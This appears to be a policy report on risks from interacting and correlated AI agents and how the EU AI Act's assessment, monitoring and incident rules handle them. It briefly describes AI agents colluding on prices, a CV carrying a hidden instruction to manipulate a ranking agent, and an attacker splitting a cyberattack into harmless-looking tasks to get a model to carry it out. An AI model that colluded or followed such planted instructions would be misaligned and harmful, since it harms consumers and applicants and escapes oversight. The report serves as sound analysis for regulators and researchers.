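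If every agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 are left, and these grow back to 100. The five agents can do this indefinitely. If every agent takes 12 tonnes, 40 are left and grow back to only 80. Another month at that rate leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tonnes from a lake that holds 40, and they empty it.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested used up the shared resource they were managing, such as the fish in a lake. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did markedly better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

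More capable models also did better at the fishing task, although greater skill was no help in the earlier example of agents slowing down a booking website. The fishing agents meet again every month and can talk, so an agent that thinks ahead can see that overfishing will reduce its catch next month and can try to persuade the others to hold back. The agents on the booking website meet once and have no way to make a deal. Improvements in models since 2024 may well have stopped the overfishing, but they are less likely to help in one-off encounters between strangers, which will be common if personal agents start dealing with each other on the open web.

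All five agents in the experiment also ran on the same model. Agents that reason identically may agree on a fair share more easily than agents from five companies would, or they may all make the same mistake about how fast fish breed.

### The same mistakes in different systems

Researchers can look for correlated failure by giving many systems the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

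Models from the same company had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors as each other, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A regulator could therefore reduce simultaneous failures by requiring a mix of providers, but by less than if each company's models failed independently. The benefit would perhaps shrink further as models improve.

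The consequences are clearest when the systems make decisions about people. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same system, they all reject the same tenth of good applicants, who then cannot get a loan from any of them.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, found a milder form of this in commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Some inputs were misclassified by every system on the market. When individual systems improved, the number of these inputs rarely fell, so the improvements mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. These systems were classifiers, not agents, but an agent that screens job applications does much the same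 work.

Models can also acquire a shared fault after release. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe how a Russian network called Pravda got pro-Kremlin stories into several AI models, which then repeated them as fact. They attribute this to interaction between systems, but correlated failure is a better description because the models only needed to draw on the same polluted sources, not to deal with each other.

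### Why there are few incidents to point to

None of the real cases that Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite is an accident in which language-model agents with different owners did serious harm by interacting. The petrol stations and the flash crash of 2010 involved older and simpler programs. The Pravda case involved shared sources. Their remaining example is a cyberattack that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. A state-linked attacker split the work into harmless-looking tasks and had Anthropic's Claude carry them out. One attacker directed all the agents, so they were not a population in the sense used here.

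A sceptic can fairly say that product law should not be based on a danger with so few examples. Darius and colleagues say research on the systemic risks of interacting AI is only beginning, and they identify risks mainly by constructing scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. A scenario can show that a failure is conceivable but not how often to expect it. In mid-2026, companies were rarely connecting their agents to anyone else's deliberately, so there has also been limited opportunity for accidents.

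But the lack of incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because harm from interaction is hard to notice. Drivers in Germany couldn't tell that their petrol cost a few cents more than it might have. The researchers could find out only because stations must disclose their prices, and few other industries keep such records. Even when people know that something has gone wrong, they may not find the cause. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of failed tasks involving several agents. The best AI system identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of them, even with complete logs. After an accident between two companies' agents, each company would have only its own logs.

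Some insurers do not seem reassured by how few incidents have been recorded. According to Fernández Ashman and colleagues, Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley have sought to exclude AI liabilities that arise from systemic risks.

### What experts expect

Where there are few incidents to count, researchers have asked experts for estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the 24 kinds of risk covered was "multi-agent risks", which includes conflict, collusion and cascading failures. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in this one.

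The top five risks for severity over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among them, or among the five risks that the full panel most often named as a top concern.

The ranking is less informative than it seems, because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separated the first risk from the fifth. The panel's estimates were also high. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, it gave each of the 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that the participants are not trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend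 to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

The survey also made experts treat each risk as separate, which suits multi-agent risk badly. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. If that is right, the scores for cyberattacks or false information already include some of the harm that interacting agents might do, and the separate score for multi-agent risk is too low. This may help explain why work on interactions between agents consistently ranked high in *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists which areas of AI safety and security research were most promising. That survey scored importance together with how much progress researchers could make, so a neglected problem with obvious next steps could rank high without being the most dangerous.

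The participant who spoke of a catalyst thought that controls on individual systems could deal with much of the problem. For example, agents that coordinate a cyberattack are a threat only if each of them is willing to take part. Another participant feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off when they behaved in unforeseen ways. The two were thinking of different failures. Better controls on each agent could stop many attacks, because at least one agent has to do something it should refuse to do. Such controls would have done little about petrol prices in Germany, because each station's software was doing what the station had bought it to do.

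## What does conformity assessment under the EU AI Act examine?

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems, which it defines by their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. Setting petrol prices is not a listed purpose, so the pricing software at Germany's petrol stations would not need an assessment, however many stations used it. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it in a technical file and check it against the Act's requirements, in some cases with an outside body. These steps concern one system at a time, but the Act mentions other systems in a few places, and experts disagree about how much those mentions cover.

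### Which agents need an assessment

Article 6 makes two kinds of AI system high-risk. The first is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. The second is a system whose intended purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive, and it does not include share trading, online shopping or retail pricing.

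The Commission can add uses, but only within the eight areas. Under the amended law, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must first consider how widely people use such systems, how many people they could harm, and whether those people can opt out. Scale therefore matters much more when the Commission decides which kinds of system to regulate than when a provider assesses its own product.

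A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This could bring many general-purpose agents under the law. If a provider presents an agent as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as intended too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. Having a person approve the results does not by itself change the classification.

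Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system. National authorities can ask to see those reasons.

### What the provider has to examine

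Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must estimate those risks, along with the risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

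The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, in Article 3(13), includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Suppose an applicant's agent writes a CV containing a hidden instruction to rank that applicant first. The provider of an employer's ranking agent could foresee this and test for it by feeding its own agent such CVs. But misuse means use outside the intended purpose, and rival pricing agents that keep prices high are doing exactly what their owners bought them for. For intended use, Article 9 does not mention other AI systems, although "reasonably foreseeable risks" is broad enough to include their effects. (Article 9(4) does refer to "possible interaction", but it means interaction between the Act's own requirements.)

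Article 9 also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A collision between two vehicles controlled by AI agents would endanger health and safety, but it is much harder to argue that collusion between pricing agents violates a fundamental right by adding four cents to a litre of petrol. Even if pricing agents were classed as high-risk, Article 9 might therefore not require their providers to consider collusion.

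Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in themselves or their surroundings, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". This requirement applies well to errors that cascade from one agent to another. If a forecasting agent might receive an invented sales figure from another agent, its provider can send it false figures and see how it responds.

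However, resilience only protects the agent from its surroundings. A trading agent that keeps working perfectly while its sales deepen a crash is still robust in the sense of Article 15. The article also requires providers to address feedback loops, but only those in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs, as when a ranking agent learns from the careers of people it helped to hire.

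Annex IV requires the technical file to describe how the system interacts or can interact with outside hardware and software, "including with other AI systems". The file must also cover any pre-trained systems from other companies that the provider used, which for most agents would include the underlying model. Both requirements call for descriptions rather than tests. An authority that collected enough files could use them to map which agents connect to each other and which share a model, but the assessment doesn't require anyone to do so.

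### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the assessor depends on the type of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | An outside body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | Whoever the law on that product specifies, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

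Most high-risk agents would fall in the second row. Under the Annex VI procedure that applies to them, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical file to see whether the AI system complies, and confirms that the development process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which is not a certification as ISO and IEC define the term.

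Annex VII sets out the procedure for assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body. The body examines the provider's quality management and technical file. It can obtain the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own, and it conducts periodic audits. This is a much stronger check on the individual agent, but it still covers only the system in the application. A body that assessed several competitors might notice that they all relied on one model, but it would have to decide on each application separately and keep each client's documents confidential.

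None of this had begun for high-risk systems by December 2026. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, better known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to the dates in the table. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted it in July. Its stated reason is that compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and some countries were slow to set up their authorities and assessment bodies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication, with entry into force three days later, so the postponement took effect less than a week before the first deadline.

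The Act also exempts most systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. For some years, a real population of agents is therefore likely to include assessed agents, older unassessed ones, and others whose purpose is not on the list.

### Does Article 9(3) exclude population risks?

Article 9(3) limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The 2026 amendment left this limit unchanged. Because the limit depends on whether the provider can reduce a risk, the duty can cover risks that come from a population of agents, even though no provider controls the population.

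If the trading agents in the earlier example were high-risk, a provider could design its agent to react less strongly to falling prices. It could also provide technical information by stating in the instructions how many such agents a market can safely hold. Article 13 already requires instructions to mention known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. Similarly, a provider can reduce contagion by making its agent harder to fool.

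The agents that slowed down a booking website are a harder case. A provider could easily stop its agent from refreshing constantly, but that would make the agent worse for its customers. The Act does not settle whether a provider can "reasonably" be expected to do this, and competitors whose agents kept refreshing would take its customers.

Article 9(3) excludes any remedy that only someone other than the provider can supply, such as a cap on the number of agents, a limit on how much of a market relies on one model, or a website's restriction on requests. So a provider has to address its own contribution to a population risk, if that risk is foreseeable and threatens a protected interest, but not the rest of the risk.

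The greater difficulty is that nobody has to add up the contributions. Each provider judges whether the remaining risk of its own system is acceptable. A single trading agent affects the price so little that any provider could defend the effect as acceptable. Fifty providers could each be right about that, and their agents could still cause a crash together. Deleting Article 9(3) would not solve this, because a provider would still assess only its own system and might not know how many others there were.

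### When linked agents count as one system

The European Commission's draft guidelines extend assessment to some combinations of AI systems. When several systems form part of a larger one and their joint results materially influence an individual decision, the Commission would classify the combination as a single system. The draft explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a particularly helpful signal now that agentic systems are becoming common.

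Suppose a provider sells employers a screening agent and a ranking agent. The screening agent sorts the degrees on each applicant's CV into standard categories. The ranking agent scores the results and lists the five best applicants. The screening agent might be exempt on its own, because sorting degrees without judging them could count as preparatory work. But the ranking agent uses its output, and the ranking influences who gets an interview, so under the draft the two agents are one high-risk system.

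A joint assessment can find faults that separate ones would miss. The screening agent might file every foreign degree it does not recognise under "other", which is accurate. The ranking agent might give no points for "other", which is sensible if the category usually contains hobby courses. Together they would put many foreign graduates at the bottom of the list. A provider would discover the problem by comparing the final rankings of equally qualified applicants with domestic and foreign degrees.

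The rule does not require all the parts to come from one provider. If an employer links one company's screening agent to another's ranking agent, their joint results influence an individual decision just as much. It is less clear who would have to assess the combination. The employer might be responsible, because Article 25 makes a deployer take on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

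All of this is provisional. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a 2 February deadline, and accepted comments until 23 July. It appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable, but it was written when comments were still due to close in June. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

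### Two hundred employers, one model

The single-system rule covers only agents that contribute to "an individual decision." Suppose ten providers sell competing ranking agents, all built on the same general-purpose model, and each supplies 20 employers. A thousand qualified people apply to all 200 employers. Each agent wrongly rejects 5% of them. No two employers' agents contribute to the same decision, so the rule does not treat them as one system, and each provider assesses its own product.

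The employers make 10,000 wrongful rejections. If every employer's agent made independent mistakes, the average applicant would be wrongly rejected by ten employers and assessed correctly by the other 190. But if the shared model makes all the agents wrongly reject the same applicants, 50 people are rejected by all 200 employers and the other 950 are never wrongly rejected. Each technical file shows a 5% error rate in both cases, even though the 50 have no chance of a job in the second.

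The case is hypothetical and deliberately extreme. Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlap heavily but not completely, so a real labour market would probably fall between these two outcomes.

All ten agents could pass each step of the procedure. They are all high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking applicants, even when recruiters can override the result. If the 50 rejected applicants mostly belonged to one sex or ethnic group, the required bias checks should reveal it in each agent separately, but the applicants might share only an unusual career path. Each agent would treat the same applicant the same way every time, which fits the Act's requirement that systems perform consistently. Because providers of employment systems assess themselves, no outside body would see any of the ten files before sale.

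Article 9 might still require a provider to consider the problem. The provider knows which model it uses, and it may know that many of its competitors use it too. It could switch models or advise employers to have people read some of the rejected applications, and both options satisfy Article 9(3).

Suppose one provider switches to a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the others' but slightly more frequent, at 6%. Of the 50 people who were shut out everywhere, 47 would no longer be wrongly rejected by that provider's 20 customers, and only about three would still be rejected by all 200 employers. Yet the provider's own test results would get worse, with 60 qualified applicants wrongly rejected instead of 50. This is the regulator's dilemma from banking, and a conformity assessment that counts only each product's own errors discourages providers from making a switch that would be good for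 applicants.

The problem would be easier to deal with under the Act if one provider supplied all 200 employers. There would still be 200 deployers, but only one design, one risk assessment and one company that could foresee what its product would do across the whole market. The assessment is therefore better placed to catch a correlated failure when a single company dominates than when several companies compete using the same model.

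### When an assessed agent changes

An assessment describes a system at one moment, so the Act requires a new one after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count, even if they result from the system continuing to learn.

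*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a new assessment. Ferrario argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper functioning and how well it meets them. By that standard, this system has become a new one unless the provider had specified the changes beforehand and the system tolerates them.

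Agents can also change without being retrained, as they accumulate memories, adjust their plans based on earlier results and encounter new tools. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, because its provider cannot show that the changes were planned or that the agent still complies. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

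This is strict for individual agents, but it doesn't address changes in the population around them. In small German petrol markets, margins rose when the last station adopted pricing software. The software at the other stations had not changed. If it then learnt to respond differently to its new rivals, it was doing what its developer had designed it to do. So even under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the last station's adoption, which was the change that mattered most, would probably not have required a new assessment.

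Ferrario also points out that the Act itself contains no test for when two coexisting systems count as the same one. He proposes comparing their function, their requirements and how well they meet those requirements. This would help an authority decide whether evidence about one system applies to another, but it would not identify correlated failure, because ranking agents with identical error rates can reject different people, and agents that differ in price, speed and accuracy can reject the same ones.

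### Is a single system the wrong object?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the problem lies in the Act's underlying approach rather than in any one article. They criticise "artifact-centric regulation", which treats an AI model or system as a distinct object that a regulator can examine. In their view, the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have clearly separate roles. They call these assumptions brittle for agents.

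Gardhouse and colleagues open with a vending machine business that Anthropic had its model Claude run. The first version lost money in the company's offices. An improved version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did substantially better there. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The example illustrates well how little a test in one setting may reveal about another. It is weaker evidence about populations, since people exploited an agent that was bad at business. Most of the problems that Gardhouse and colleagues analyse, such as unreliable performance, misuse and poor oversight, can arise with one agent, so their criticism would apply even if agents never interacted.

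The opposing view is that the Act is technology-neutral and already covers agents. Nannini and colleagues note that lawmakers defined AI systems by what they do, to avoid rewriting the law for each new design. They believe the framework addresses the risks of agents in principle, although applying it requires more work. The provisions on foreseeable misuse, resilience to other systems and documentation of outside connections support this reading, because they can require a provider to consider what its product will interact with even without using the word "agent".

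The neutral reading works well for some interactions. Under the Commission's draft, an agent that tailors an applicant's CV to a vacancy would not be high-risk, because the applicant controls it, not the employer. Half of the agents in an automated job market might therefore need no assessment. The provider of an employer's ranking agent can still foresee receiving many tailored CVs, test its agent with them and adjust it if the scores stop reflecting ability, without anyone having to assess the applicants' agents.

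The two sides also interpret the law's strictness differently. If an agent's behaviour drifts so much that its provider cannot trace the changes, Gardhouse and colleagues can cite this as evidence that the law's assumptions have failed. On Nannini and colleagues' account, the agent does not comply with the law, and its provider may not sell it for high-risk uses. For a single agent, the second interpretation is persuasive, because a requirement that some products cannot meet is not necessarily a gap in the law.

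It is much less persuasive for the 200 employers, because their ranking agents could all be stable, traceable and fully compliant and the harm would remain. Read neutrally, the Act can cover an interaction when testing one agent with realistic inputs would show the problem. It cannot cover a harm that arises only from the agents' combined effect, because the assessment makes no one responsible for that effect, and on this point the charge of artifact-centric regulation is right.

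### What the standards have yet to decide

How much a provider must do in practice will depend on harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn the Act's general requirements into specific ones. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

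Only one standard, EN 18286, was ready by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it gained legal effect on 14 October. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and not how its agents behave around others.

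Any requirement to test with other agents would come from the standards on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, which were still in development. Based on public information, Nannini and colleagues expect the risk management standard to make providers consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit, predicted that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. The report is not independent support for *Regulating AI Agents*, because Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society.

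The missing standards also affect who does the checking. If they are still unavailable in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside body to assess it. Providers in the other seven areas will still assess their own systems, and each will have to decide how many other agents, if any, to include in its tests.

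## Can monitoring and model rules catch what the assessment misses?

The AI Act also applies after a system is on sale. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them and report serious incidents, authorities can act against a system that complies but is still dangerous, and the makers of the most capable models have separate duties. These measures could reveal more than a pre-market check because the agents are by then operating alongside each other. In the case of the ten providers whose ranking agents shut the same 50 people out of 200 employers, anyone with all the hiring data could easily find those people, but the Act does not clearly give anyone both the data and a reason to look.

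### What each provider sees after sale

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This analysis must cover, "where relevant", the system's interaction with other AI systems (Article 72(2)). Nugteren calls this progress but objects that each provider analyses only its own system's interactions, and that there is no mechanism for sharing the findings.

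Each provider of ranking agents serves 20 employers. A provider that pooled its customers' data could discover that all 20 had wrongly rejected the same 50 people, which would almost never happen if its agent's mistakes were random. The provider might not be alarmed, since one design should treat the same applicant the same way every time. It would also know nothing about the other 180 employers. And because the ten agents never deal with each other, a provider could argue that there is no "interaction" to analyse, even though agents can have correlated failures without interacting.

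The article works better when another system's output reaches the provider's own agent, as when applicants use agents to tailor their CVs.

The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for monitoring plans, which could have specified what an analysis of interactions must contain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, removed that power to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. If providers use different formats, their results will be harder for authorities to combine.

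### One system, one event

A provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that monitors products on sale. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

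*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries.

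In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues, two of whom work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticised the Commission's draft guidance on this article. They argue that it is written as if only one system contributes to an incident and harm comes from a single occurrence, when harm can build up from many. They add that it gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. They want the guidance to state that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction, and to include cumulative harm.

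The objection about single systems applies less to the Act itself, which covers indirect causes and likely links. Suppose one company's forecasting agent invents a figure, another company's ordering agent relies on it, and a hospital runs out of a medicine. If both agents are high-risk, both providers may have to report the incident. Each must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering its system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. But this preserves evidence only in the systems of providers that know they were involved, so other agents that contributed can still be changed.

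Cumulative harm is a more serious problem. The reporting deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of an incident, and harm that builds up slowly may have no such moment. The 50 applicants lose one job at a time, and no single rejection is likely to be a serious incident. If the applicants share only an unusual career path, even 200 rejections might not breach any obligation on fundamental rights. The category of widespread infringement does not help much, because it requires an act contrary to EU law. The part of the definition that covers the same practice recurring in at least three countries also requires the same operator to be responsible.

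These criticisms remain unanswered because the guidance does not seem to be finished. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented only a draft that September. Comments were open until 7 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to become legally binding in August 2026, but such guidance only helps companies comply with the law. The reporting duty in Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies to little so far because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. The first mandatory reports under it are probably a year away, so the Commission still has time to address interactions in the guidelines before anyone needs them.

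### When a compliant system is still a risk

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". If a national authority finds such a system, it must require the company responsible to remove the risk. The article covers a broader range of risks than the provider's own risk assessment because it includes the public interest.

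In the ranking example, switching to a different model would help the rejected applicants but worsen the provider's own test results, which gives the provider a reason not to switch. An authority could use Article 82 to order the provider to switch, or to have people read some of the rejected applications.

Each provider could reply that its agent affects only 20 of the 200 employers, and that the risk comes from the other nine. Article 82 applies to a system that presents a risk, but does not specify whether a small share in a larger risk is enough. Choosing a remedy is also difficult, because if the authority ordered all ten providers to switch models, they might all move to the same second-best one.

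The authority would first have to notice the problem. It could request the ten technical files and see that they list the same model, but it would need a reason to ask for them together. Article 82 also covers only high-risk systems, so the authority could not use it against petrol-pricing software or most trading agents.

### Rules for the model underneath

The Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". It defines this term more narrowly than the ordinary sense of a risk of harm to a whole market, network or society. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.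 It must also be able to spread at scale to the products built on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, based partly on how many businesses use it.

Higher petrol prices caused by simple programs would not be a systemic risk in this sense, however much drivers paid. The 50 rejected applicants are a borderline case. A fault that reaches 200 employers through one model clearly fits the part about spreading at scale, but misjudging an unusual CV may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, since weaker models presumably do it too. But more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so a provider could not assume that the problem is unrelated to capability.

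Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them in tests, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

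The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, describes how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can comply in other ways. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harm from interacting agents is not one of them, although a provider may have to identify it as a further risk.

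The Code does include interaction among the possible sources of risk. Nugteren points out that it lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems as tendencies to evaluate, and that its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. Nugteren describes these techniques as required, but the Code offers them as one example of a suitable measure, alongside others such as filtering a model's outputs, so a provider could follow the Code without adopting them.

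### Can testing a model's tendencies reveal interaction effects?

Nugteren argues that tests of a model's tendencies cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. That depends on the test, since evaluators could have copies of the model compete in a simulated market, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer did with GPT-4. There is probably no other way to evaluate a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

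The result of such a test applies only to the conditions that the evaluator tried, including the wording of the agents' instructions, which the model provider's customers usually write. The number of combinations of agents also grows quickly. Twenty models with five sets of instructions each make 100 versions of a pricing agent, which can form 5,050 different pairs and 171,700 groups of three. Testing every pair is feasible, but testing every group soon becomes impossible as the groups get larger.

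Some effects do not correspond to any tendency of the model. In the experiment on naming conventions, a bias could arise in a group of agents that had none individually. In the example of the falling market, the danger depends on how many agents are trading. A model evaluation could measure how strongly an agent reacts, but the provider may not know how many customers will use its model for trading, let alone how many traders will use a competitor's.

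The Code is therefore most useful against collusion and conflict, which a provider can recreate with a few copies of its own model. It is much less useful when the harm depends on the number of agents or the mix of models.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 lets a panel of independent experts alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The AI Office can then demand information from the provider or evaluate the model. The panel has 60 members, whose expertise includes "emergent systemic risks", according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

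Article 90 fits the ranking case best of these instruments, because the panel can look at a model across all the products that use it, whereas each provider looks at one product. If researchers showed that ten ranking agents rejected the same people, the panel could raise the matter without waiting for any provider to find a fault in its own system.

However, an alert has to be about a model, so if 50 trading agents running on 15 different models crashed a market together, the panel would have to say which of the 15 posed the risk. Its members also serve part-time and don't routinely receive monitoring data from deployed agents, so they would depend on outside research or on information the AI Office obtained for them. The panel does not appear to have issued a public alert by early December 2026.

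### What Nugteren would change

Nugteren makes nine recommendations and considers all of them achievable through guidance, technical standards and greater expertise at the AI Office.

A provider that can foresee its agent meeting other companies' agents would have to test those interactions before sale. Nugteren accepts that the provider cannot test against every possible partner, so it would examine how the agent behaves under competitive pressure, when it receives conflicting instructions, and when it must coordinate with systems that have different goals. Providers could also run joint tests in a shared sandbox, a controlled environment isolated from live systems. They would document the results and state where they had not tested with other agents. Disclosing those gaps would take very little work and would at least warn buyers.

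Deployed agents would carry verifiable identifiers and keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct an exchange. The Commission would explain when providers should investigate an incident together and what they should share. Outsiders could submit evidence of suspected incidents, since they may more easily see a pattern across several providers. These measures would address the biggest weakness of Articles 72 and 73, which is that each company reports only its own part of events.

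Model providers report to the Commission's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, which Article 73 requires to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. Both kinds of report should therefore reach the Commission, so Nugteren slightly overstates the problem in saying that no authority currently receives a complete picture. But each report would still rely on one provider's logs, and the Commission would have to recognise that two reports from different countries described the same event.

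The broadest proposal is to consider treating agents above some threshold of autonomy or capability as high-risk, whatever their purpose. Nugteren would consider whether an agent can act without a prompt and which tools it can use, giving less weight to an agent that only queries a search engine than to one with access to bank accounts. This could bring shopping and trading agents under the Act for the first time. Nugteren expects the Commission to be able to make this change itself, but it can add high-risk uses only in the eight existing areas. A threshold that applied in every area would need an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council. Even then, each newly covered provider would assess only its own agent.

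### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety. By either count, the team is small for supervising the world's leading AI companies, and a population audit would add to its work.

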